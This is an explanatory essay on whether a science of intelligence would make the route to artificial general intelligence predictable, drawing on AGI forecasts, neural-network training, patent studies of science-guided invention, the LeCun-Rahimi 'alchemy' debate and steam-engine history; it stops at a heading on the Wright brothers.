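# Would a science of intelligence make the route to artificial general intelligence predictable?

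## What it means to understand intelligence and to predict a route

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, from arithmetic and writing to planning and learning a new job. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build it, largely by experiment. They train a system, test what it can do, change something and train another. Some researchers think the field works this way only because nobody understands intelligence. They expect that with a science of intelligence, developers could work out the route to AGI and what it would cost. Such a science would be a body of tested principles that explain how brains and machines learn, reason and act. The route is the sequence of methods, discoveries and resources that leads from present systems to AGI. Other researchers doubt that a science would make this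 possible. Some point out that people usually build working machines before they have a theory of them, or that researchers can already forecast progress from trends without a theory. Others think that nobody can list the missing ideas in advance.

People on all sides use "understand" and "predict" in several senses, and they do not agree on what AGI is either.

### How far away is AGI?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it as a book title in 2001 and later co-founded DeepMind. The term has since gained many more definitions, and how far away AGI is depends greatly on which one is used.

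*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, using a model that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing, and gives each ability 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 in about 2028, but two points make a poor forecast. The total also doesn't show that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience.

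The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), used a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must be commercial and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

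So answers to the same question can be a few years or a few decades. Some of that gap comes from asking different people in different ways, but the threshold for what counts as general intelligence matters even on a single site. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, expect the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030.

### Who thinks it is already here

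In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four professors at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already qualify as artificial general intelligence. As Johnson reported for the university, they set out three tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation through expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, to revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. They also argued that it makes no sense to require a machine to know everything or never err, because no person meets that standard.

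Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this confuses test scores with intelligence. They argue that the term always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that companies train models on material close to the tests.

The argument intensified again in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, under the standard setup, and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers caution that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

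Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found the field's veterans split over whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, which were general though not very good. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, thinks a creative spark is missing. In November, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judged that AI had "almost" reached AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, more radically, that human cognition is not general, so a definition that takes humans as its measure contradicts itself.

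This disagreement is partly about how models cope with novelty, but it seems to be more about what should count as AGI. If the San Diego group is right, developers have already reached AGI without a science of intelligence. As Bergen says, "we do not understand why we were successful."

### How a neural network gets its abilities

It may seem odd that people can build a thing and not understand it. The reason lies in how they build it.

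A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent a piece of text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs numbers that represent a guess. The multipliers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first guesses are useless.

To train a language model, a developer feeds it text and has it guess each next word. The network gives every candidate word a probability. A formula then turns the probability of the word that actually came next into a number, the loss, which measures the prediction error. The usual formula is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the network gave the right word a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. Next, the training program calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the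 loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

It repeats this with more and more text. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) puts the total for a modern language model at around ten trillion words. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant.

Developers choose a language model's layer arrangement, number of weights, training text, loss formula and step size, but they do not write its abilities or specify what it needs to know. A programmer can point to the line of a payroll program that calculates the tax, but a language model has no such line for grammar or arithmetic. It has billions of weights that happen to make good predictions, and one way to predict the word after "seventeen plus twenty-five makes" is to be able to add. Agüera y Arcas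 similarly argues that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world.

### Four things "understanding intelligence" can mean

The most modest kind of understanding is a definition of intelligence. In a well-known 2007 proposal, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Burnell and colleagues offer a more practical version, which would compare an AI system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. They deliberately cover what a system accomplishes and leave out how it does so. Such a definition helps people recognize AGI when they have it, and it can expose a gap, such as the zeros for memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how to fill that gap.

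Understanding could also mean explaining how intelligence arises from the brain's roughly hundred billion neurons and hundred trillion connections. The appeal is that brains are so efficient. By Ganguli's figures, a language model needs a hundred thousand times as many words as the hundred million or so a person encounters, and training one can take tens of megawatts, compared with the 20 watts a brain runs on. Knowing how brains manage this might suggest better machines. It might also prove irrelevant, since today's language models do not closely copy the brain's structure, as Bergmann and Downie (2024) observe in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*

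A theory of the learning process would instead explain how the data, the size of the network and the rule for changing weights together determine what training produces. In 2026 some researchers named this hoped-for theory learning mechanics, and pieces of it exist. One old worry was that training would get stuck while the loss was still high, like a ball that comes to rest in a high valley. Ganguli explains why this rarely happens. The ball is stuck only if every direction leads up, and a network has billions of directions. As a crude simplification, suppose a coin flip decides whether each direction leads up or down. With two directions, one spot in four would be a trap; with a hundred, fewer than one in 10³⁰ would be. So there is almost always some way down until the loss is already low.

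Finally, understanding intelligence can mean explaining what a particular trained system has learned, that is, which parts of the network produce which behavior and by what method. Test results alone don't establish this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers, so the same output came from different ways of judging.

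A good theory of learning might not explain what happens inside any one model. Similarly, a biologist can know the theory of evolution thoroughly and still have no idea how a certain beetle digests wood, and dissecting the beetle will not reveal the theory of evolution.

Ganguli borrows a standard for understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a physical system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, engineers can say roughly how water will flow around a bridge pier without computing the whole flow. By that standard, developers do not yet understand a network if they can find out what it will do only by training it and observing the result. The standard also allows for degrees of understanding. Physicists have exact answers for a few simple flows and rougher approximations for the rest.

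### Four things to predict

A developer might want to know which method will work. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin, whom Bergmann and Downie cite, listed three broad candidates: closely emulate the brain in software, invent a design unlike either the brain or existing AI, or combine existing specialized systems. A theory that ruled out even one of these would save developers a lot of work.

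Predicting the route also means estimating how much data, computation, energy and money a given method would need. Developers can already use scaling laws to help with this. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation.

Predicting the route to artificial general intelligence is separate from predicting when it will arrive. The arrival date depends on resources and on how quickly people have ideas, build data centers and raise funds, and no theory of intelligence covers those.

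The last part of predicting a route is predicting what a system will be able to do at each stage. This is hard even over a few months. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that more than four-fifths of the gain the panel expected by December had arrived within three weeks.

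Success at one of these predictions does not guarantee success at another. Someone who has lost their keys at home can predict that one method, searching every room, will find them within an hour, but not when in that hour they will turn up. If the keys may have fallen out on the way home, the person cannot predict the maximum time either.

That last case resembles open-ended search, research in which neither the solution nor the full list of candidates is known beforehand. In engineering, which is treated here as the opposite, people work toward a goal by known principles, so they can estimate the cost and the result before they build. The dispute is about whether a science of intelligence would turn open-ended search into engineering. More exactly, it is about which kind of understanding, if any, would let researchers predict the method, the resources, the date or the abilities, and how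 much of that they can already predict without it.

### Who needs the answer

A laboratory that could rule out methods on paper would need fewer large training runs, which tie up money and machines. The date of AGI's arrival has also mattered to laboratories because of contracts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which an expert panel would have had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu. The same article counts four incompatible definitions of AGI in use, from economic value to the speed-up of research. A single model can meet one definition and fail another, which would give the two companies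 a reason to prefer a fixed term.

Funders are mainly concerned with cost and timing. Scaling laws have helped motivate very large investments in computing and energy, which Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, calls "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. More money should speed up the remaining steps if they are engineering, but if some of them require open-ended search, investors could pay for all the data centers and still lack an idea that AGI needs.

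Governments need to know when advanced AI systems will arrive and what they will be able to do, but the forecasts they get are hard to reconcile. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports this forecast but is skeptical of the date. An official who accepted the date would have had about two years to prepare, compared with about twenty-five under the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which defined the system differently.

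## The view that understanding would supply a map

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in 1955, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were needed to match human intelligence. He concluded that "it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved" (McCarthy, 2007).

McCarthy blamed missing ideas rather than slow machines. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." Whenever people did a task better than a computer, or a computer needed a huge amount of calculation to keep up, he concluded that the program's designers did not understand the mental mechanisms behind the task. A few researchers disagreed and thought that people could reach human-level AI by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast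 stores of facts. If they were right, AGI was a large but ordinary engineering project, and someone could have estimated its cost by counting the programs and the facts.

McCarthy's inference that the date is unpredictable because ideas are missing does not imply that the route would be predictable once researchers had those ideas. Developers could have every idea they need and still be unable to predict the route. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best first move, but nobody has been able to work out from them what that move is.

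So the view that understanding would supply a map needs an argument of its own. It could go like this:

1. Developers cannot predict the route to AGI today mainly because they do not understand intelligence, and only secondarily because money, chips and politics are hard to predict.
2. Intelligence rests on a few principles that hold for both brains and machines, and researchers can discover them.
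3. With those principles, developers could tell which designs will work without building them all.
4. They could also calculate how much data, computation and money a working design needs.
5. Therefore, once researchers have the principles, developers can predict the route to AGI and what it will cost.

McCarthy's remarks support the claim that ideas are the bottleneck, but Go shows how that claim can be only partly right. In 2007 Go programs were very weak, which McCarthy called "scandalous". He thought the cause was that programmers did not understand how players mentally divide a position into parts, analyze each part and then consider how the parts interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Its developers had trained neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself, and combined the networks with a search through possible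 moves. They had not written in the method McCarthy described. New ideas were necessary, but they were not the ones he had named, and no computer of the 1970s could have run the program.

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (January 2026), Tomaso Poggio and John Gabrieli argue that intelligence rests on a few principles. They compare the principles they hope for to the conservation laws of physics. They reason that since evolution produced intelligence in animals and engineers have now produced it in machines, the two kinds of intelligence must work for related reasons. That is plausible, but the two cases are not fully independent. Engineers trained today's language models on text that people wrote, so some of the resemblance may come from the text.

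Even if the principles exist, they may be too general to help a developer much. Conservation of energy, for example, is a fundamental principle that lets engineers reject perpetual-motion machines without testing them, but it doesn't help them choose between a petrol engine and a diesel. Most of the argument therefore depends on how much guidance a theory gives, and other technologies provide some evidence about that.

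### Invention as a search through combinations

In *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson asked how science speeds up invention. They treat invention as a search for a new combination of components that works. The components may be objects, practices or steps in a manufacturing process. The car, for instance, combines the bicycle, the horse carriage and the internal combustion engine.

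How hard this is depends on whether the components are modular or coupled. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, which explains the research to managers, calls a design modular if changing one part has little effect on the others, and coupled if a small change to one part can transform the behavior of the whole. In silicon, for example, an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change the electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000.

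Suppose a device has three components, each with ten options, only one of which is right. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible devices. If the components are modular, the inventor can test each one separately and needs at most 30 tests. If they are completely coupled, so that the device does nothing until all three are right, the inventor may need 1,000.

The researchers picture the possible combinations of components as a landscape, where height represents how well each combination works. The inventor walks through it in fog, able to see only the ground nearby. If the components are modular, the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, and the inventor can reach the top by always going uphill. Coupled components produce many peaks, like the Alps, so an inventor who only goes uphill gets stuck on a foothill. Science can then serve as a map that shows where the higher ground is.

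Fleming and Sorenson name three ways science guides inventors. It leads them more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless ones, and gives them a reason to continue after failures. The managers' article has an example of each, though the examples don't fit the three categories neatly.

Its example of science leading inventors to something useful is the inkjet printer. Lord Kelvin published the basic concept in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars on printers that remained fragile and unreliable. The chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded by learning the physics of superheated liquids. But John Vaught, a technician there, made the initial breakthrough before colleagues read about bubble formation in physics journals, so science seems to have helped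 more with developing the printer than with the initial discovery.

In the 1980s Lord Corporation, which makes adhesives and dampers, wanted a damper whose resistance it could adjust. It struggled with fluids that thicken in an electric field until an engineer, Dave Carlson, calculated that even the best possible version would be impractical. The company then switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field. Carlson's calculation did what a map should do and saved the company from more years of wasted work. But Lord's researchers still had to try a variety of materials before they found that oil with iron filings and additives worked best.

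At the drug company Eli Lilly, David Wong kept studying a group of compounds related to the allergy drug Benadryl, although they had shown no promise against depression. He continued because he had a theory about how brain cells take up the chemical serotonin, and the search eventually led to Prozac. But a mistaken theory can also keep people searching, and management articles rarely cover those searches.

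An inventor without a map can still succeed by trying many things. To develop the light bulb, Thomas Edison's laboratory tested about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes the success of such searches to cheap trials and a clear test, which for Edison was how long the bulb stayed lit. Drug companies that test huge numbers of compounds have done less well, partly because a test on cells poorly predicts what a drug will do in a patient. AI developers are somewhere in between. They can run small experiments cheaply and score them automatically, but a small network may not behave like a large one, and people do not agree on what test a system must pass to count as AGI.

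### What the patents show

To test their idea, Fleming and Sorenson needed to measure how coupled an invention's components were. They used the US Patent Office's classification, which assigns each patent to one or more narrow technical subclasses, and treated the subclasses as components. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), who use the same measure in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, give the formula. Each subclass first gets a score for how easily inventors have combined it with others:

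ease of recombination = number of other subclasses it has appeared with ÷ number of earlier patents in it

A patent's coupling is then the number of its subclasses divided by the sum of their scores. Take a patent with two subclasses, each of which contains 100 earlier patents. If each subclass has appeared with 80 others, both scores are 0.8 and the patent's coupling is 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25. If each has appeared with only 20 others, the coupling is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. The reasoning is that inventors combine a component with few others when it is hard to combine. This is a reasonable but indirect measure of difficulty, since a component may also have few partners because nobody has tried other combinations.

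In an earlier study, Fleming and Sorenson found that the most useful inventions came from components with an intermediate degree of coupling. New combinations of loosely coupled components offer little gain, and inventors struggle to find useful combinations of highly coupled ones. The 2004 study found that science helps most when components are highly coupled. A map adds little when they are modular, because inventors can do well enough by trial and error.

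The size of the benefit is harder to determine. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, searching coupled components with the help of science produces inventions that are on average twice as important as those from modular recombination, measured by how often later patents cite them. The two strategies differ in both their components and their use of science, so the difference cannot all be attributed to science. The average is also a poor guide to how any single project will turn out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation* describes a distribution in which almost all inventions are useless and very few are breakthroughs.

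A more basic problem for predicting a route is that patents come from searches that succeeded. Patent records leave out most of the failed searches, and they do not include how long the successful ones took or how long the inventors had expected them to take. So although the records are decent evidence that science helps people find better combinations, they do not show that it helps people forecast when they will find them or at what cost.

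Later work suggests that science may be especially useful far from existing technology. Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020), in *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, looked at about 1.5 million US patents from applications filed between 1990 and 2000 and picked out the 8% that differed by at least two subclasses from every earlier patent. On average, later patents cited these outliers about 21 times, compared with 17 times for the rest. They also interviewed inventors of some of the most distant outliers, and propose that three processes tend to lead to such inventions, namely scientific reasoning, long chains of search, and combining distant fields. They describe their analysis as exploratory. Clancy, in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, reads a set of patent studies similarly, but calls the map "imperfect" and notes that only a minority of new technologies rely on science directly.

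A map would help AI developers more if their designs are coupled. MIT Sloan Management Review lists some signs of a coupled design, including that inventors find it difficult to explain why an innovation works, that it works only within a narrow range of settings, and that a small change can crash the whole system. Training neural networks shows similar signs. If the step size is a little too large, the loss can shoot up instead of falling, and the best step size can change when the developer enlarges the network. On the other hand, developers have made steady progress for years by enlarging networks of the same basic design, which suggests less coupling. If this approach leads all the way to AGI, a science of intelligence would do little more than save them some money. If progress stops short of AGI, they would need the science badly.

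### Techniques that work for unknown reasons

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls the knowledge of why a technique works its epistemic base. People can use a technique whose base is very narrow, knowing little more than that it works. But then they have trouble adapting it to new purposes or fixing it when it fails, and they waste effort on things that a better-informed person would know are impossible. Mokyr claims that such techniques tend to improve for a while and then stop improving.

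Vaccination illustrates this. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that infecting people with cowpox protected them from smallpox. He did not know that microbes cause disease, so he had no method for protecting people from other diseases. No vaccine for a second disease existed until around 1880, when Louis Pasteur, who knew that microbes cause disease, developed the first of several he would produce within a few years.

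In the Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr divides useful knowledge into knowledge "what", which includes science, and knowledge "how", which includes technology. Advances in each lead to advances in the other. In 1830, for example, Joseph Jackson Lister designed a microscope lens that removed the blur and false colors of earlier ones. Scientists could then see bacteria clearly, and what they learned transformed medicine. In Mokyr's metaphor, inventors get taller ladders as the scientific base of technology grows, so they can reach fruit that once hung too high.

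Applied to AI, Mokyr's account implies that progress by trial and error may stall. The epistemic base of neural networks is fairly narrow, though wider than Jenner's because developers know exactly what calculations a network performs. It is less clear that progress has stalled so far. AI has continued to improve quickly on its present base, and Mokyr's account does not include a way to predict when a technique will stop improving.

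Broad knowledge of a field doesn't guarantee a timetable either. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Biologists understood viruses and vaccines far better than Pasteur had, and they knew what kind of thing to look for. But HIV mutates so quickly that the methods behind earlier vaccines failed, and forty years later there was still no working vaccine.

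### A shorter search can still be hard to time

A theory of intelligence could make the search for AGI shorter or more predictable. These benefits are easy to confuse, but a simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose developers have 1,000 possible designs for AGI, exactly one of which works, and they have no idea which. They test the designs in random order, without repeats, and each test takes a week.

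The working design is equally likely to turn up in any week from the first to the thousandth, so the average wait is (1,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 500.5 weeks, or nearly ten years. The chance of success is 5% within the first 50 weeks and 95% within 950, so a sensible forecast would be between one and eighteen years.

Now suppose a theory of intelligence rules out 990 designs and leaves ten, one of which works. The average wait falls to (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 weeks, about a ninetieth of what it was, and the 5 to 95 percent range becomes one to ten weeks.

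The search is still almost as uncertain in proportion to its length, though. The top of the range was 19 times the bottom before the theory and is ten times the bottom now, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, falls only from 58% of the average to 52%. The developers still do not know which of the remaining designs will work, so they cannot say whether they will finish early or late. The theory would have to leave a single design to remove that uncertainty.

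A funder with money for three months can safely pay for a search that takes at most ten weeks, and won't care that the finishing date could be off by a factor of ten. For that funder, the theory has in practice turned the project into engineering. But if each test took a year instead of a week, as it could if every test were a huge training run, the search would take anywhere from one to ten years even with the theory, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast.

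This assumes that the theory is correct. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and that the working design is among the 990 it ruled out. After ten failures, the developers would have to go back and test those. The average wait would then be 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 505.5 = 55.5 weeks, ten times as long as with a theory that is certainly right, and the search could take anywhere from one week to 1,000. A theory that is probably right would still make the search about a ninth as long, on average, as it would be with no theory, but it would be a very poor basis for predicting when the search will end.

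The three-component device from earlier also has 1,000 versions. If its developers can test each component separately, they can keep the search short without a theory. The length of the search is also easier to predict, because good and bad luck on the three components partly cancel out.

| Situation | Average wait (weeks) | 5 to 95 percent range (weeks) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
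| 1,000 designs, no theory | 500.5 | 50 to 950 | 19 |
| A correct theory leaves ten designs | 5.5 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| The same theory, with a 10% chance that it is wrong | 55.5 | 1 to 505 | 505 |
| No theory, but three components that developers can test separately | 16.5 | 8 to 25 | about 3 |

A theory could improve prediction more by showing developers how to split AGI into separately testable parts than by shortening the list of complete designs. It is not obvious that intelligence can be split this way.

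The example favors the view in two ways. It assumes that the working design is on the list of 1,000, which some critics deny. It also leaves out the time it takes to find the theory. If McCarthy was right that nobody can predict when fundamental ideas will arrive, then nobody can predict when a theory of intelligence will arrive either. A developer waiting for the theory could predict how long the search through the list would take, but not when it could start.

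### What its advocates promise

The strongest advocates of a science of intelligence make weaker claims for it than those in the five-step argument. Poggio and Gabrieli compare AI today to electricity between 1800, when Alessandro Volta built the first battery, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, which they date to 1864. During that period, people made useful electrical devices without a general theory of how they worked. Poggio and Gabrieli think AI's present reliance on intuition and brute force is "likely unsustainable", and they propose two mathematical principles as a start on the missing theory.

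The comparison supports their view. Maxwell's equations implied that electrical disturbances should travel through space as waves. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s, and radio followed in the 1890s. The theory led to a technology that trial and error might have taken much longer to find. But nobody in 1864 could have used the equations to work out when radio would arrive or what it would cost. Hertz's experiment alone took more than twenty years to follow from the theory.

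Poggio and Gabrieli also offer no timetable for AGI, and they do not say that a theory would provide one. They say it would lead to AI that people can "trust, extend, and reason about." Of these, "extend" comes closest to describing a route, since someone who knows why a system works should have a better idea of how to improve it.

Ganguli proposes a larger programme with four parts. Physicists would apply the mathematics of complex systems to how large networks learn. Neuroscientists would study why brains need so much less data and energy than machines. Engineers would adapt the brain's methods to new hardware, including quantum devices in which atoms act as neurons and photons as the connections between them. Finally, researchers would build "digital twins", computer models of a brain accurate enough to experiment on.

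A digital twin has already allowed a small piece of engineering in the sense used here. Researchers built a model of an epileptic brain and used it to work out electrical signals that would control the strength of seizures. The signals worked when the researchers applied them to the actual brain. Proponents of the argument hope that developers could one day design AGI on a model in the same way, though the seizure problem was far narrower and the researchers had a working brain to copy.

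Ganguli expects the programme to produce AI that is more trustworthy, more robust and much cheaper to train and run. Understanding "could lead to better and more robust networks through rational design". Some of these improvements would directly affect the cost of AGI. If researchers learned how to train a language model on as few words as a person encounters, for example, estimates of how much data AGI requires would be far too high. Until then, the prospect of such advances makes the route harder to predict, because the more someone expects from a science of intelligence, the less they can rely on cost estimates that assume today's methods. Ganguli gives no date for AGI, and says that a digital twin good enough to explain the sense of self is very far off.

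Ganguli also concedes that if the goal is an engineering application, human understanding "is not strictly necessary (even if immensely helpful)", which weakens the case for needing a map. For example, when AI systems prove theorems, a language model guesses the next step of a proof and a separate program checks whether the step is valid. If it is not, the model tries another. The model can also learn from each proof it finds, which improves its guesses. Good guesses shorten the search much as a theory would, by picking out the few candidates worth testing, but nobody needs to know how the model picks them. This works because the checker is fast and reliable. AI developers could search for better AI designs in the same way, without a science of intelligence, to the extent that they have a good test for what they want.

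## The view that working systems come before theory

If people usually build a machine first and explain it afterwards, a science of intelligence will come too late to guide the builders of the first AGI, who will work largely by trial and error. The science might still help engineers improve AGI later. The best-known statement of this view comes from a quarrel among machine learning researchers in December 2017.

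### The alchemy quarrel

At NIPS, the field's main conference, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won an award for a paper that had proved influential. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. The comparison was only partly an insult. As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* explains, alchemists made real discoveries about metals, glass and medicines. But they believed they could turn base metals into gold, and had no theory that would have ruled this out. Rahimi worried that people were starting to rely, in health care and public debate, on systems that were just as poorly understood.

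Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, found Ali Rahimi's talk insulting and thought it was wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before the theory of optics, he wrote, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists like to study simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance.

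LeCun also thought that insisting on theory does harm, and blamed it for the machine learning community's neglect of neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that training would not get stuck, so researchers turned to methods that came with proofs. LeCun is not a neutral witness, since he developed some of the neglected methods. Slow computers and small datasets also held neural networks back. But the worry about getting stuck turned out to be mostly mistaken, so in this case the demand for a proof led researchers away from the better method.

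Rahimi answered within hours, in a softer tone, asking only for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that those would be good to have but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. He pointed out that physicists have no general formula for how a fluid flows or how three bodies move under each other's gravity. Astronomers can still predict the motions of planets and moons very accurately by calculating them step by step. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to train it, but a developer would like a theory that avoids that expense.

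Rahimi seems to have wanted systems that people could rely on, while LeCun seems to have wanted the freedom to invent new ones. A person can consistently believe that inventing systems does not require a theory but making them reliable does.

In 2026, LeCun holds that reaching AGI will take more than building systems. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that the problem is "still a scientific question". His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which would predict the consequences of actions and plan from those predictions, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun told an audience in June that better language models could be another path, but "kind of a slow way".

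This is compatible with what LeCun wrote in 2017, because the breakthroughs he has in mind are ideas for new designs rather than a theory of why designs work. But his view provides no timetable, for the same reason that McCarthy's didn't.

LeCun's own career also shows a drawback of working without a theory. For at least ten years he trained systems to predict what happens next in a video, hoping that they would learn how the physical world works. He did not expect the same approach to succeed mainly with text, and LeCun and Manyika record his surprise that such a simple form of prediction works so well there. He now explains that a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability, whereas nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to every possible video frame. This explanation doesn't depend on any recent discovery, but the success of text models looked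 unsurprising only after it had happened.

### Steam engines and the weight of air

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built the first practical steam engine with a piston, to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down. Air presses on each square inch with a force of about 14.7 pounds, and the piston was 21 inches across, with an area of 346 square inches, so with a perfect vacuum the force would have been about 5,100 pounds. The real vacuum was much poorer, but it was enough to work a pump.

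Newcomen's engine of 1712 came before anyone could explain how heat turns into work, but it depended on the weight of the air, which scientists had discovered several decades earlier. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli argued that the atmosphere holds up the mercury in a barometer. In 1648 Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up a mountain, and the mercury fell because there was less air above it. Otto von Guericke then pumped the air out of a cylinder and showed that the atmosphere would drive in the piston against the pull of a team of men. In 1690 Denis Papin got a similar effect by condensing steam in a small cylinder, the same method Newcomen's engine used.

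Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew, and he left no account of what he had read. According to one early account, the cold-water jet came from a lucky accident in which water leaked into the cylinder through a faulty joint and the piston came down much harder than before. Still, Papin had published his results, and Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698, so Newcomen probably benefited from the science at least second-hand. In Mokyr's terms, the engine had an epistemic base, though a narrow one.

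The next big improvement came from measurement. In the 1760s James Watt repaired a model of a Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow and noticed how much steam it used. He found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water had just cooled. So he let the steam condense in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut the coal an engine needed by well over half. Watt's friend Joseph Black had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter. Watt valued Black's discovery but denied that it had led to the invention.

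The general theory arrived in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work anyone could possibly get from a given amount of heat. Carnot concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In its modern form, the limit is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

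The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Suppose an engine takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and gives off its waste heat at 20 °C (293 K). Its maximum efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, however well someone builds it. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1% and Watt's a few percent, so there was plenty of room to improve. The formula also shows that hotter steam raises the limit, to 38% at 200 °C (473 K).

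Like the conservation of energy, Carnot's limit lets an engineer dismiss some proposals without testing them, and it applies to heat engines that nobody has invented. But it came too late to help anyone invent the first steam engine or to help Watt improve it. Richard Trevithick and others had already begun to use hotter, high-pressure steam about twenty years before Carnot's work. Engineers also could not use the formula to work out how to build a boiler that would not burst, or how long that would take.

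So LeCun is mostly right about steam. His reason also fits, since Carnot studied steam engines for their importance to industry.

### The Wrights and their wind tunnel

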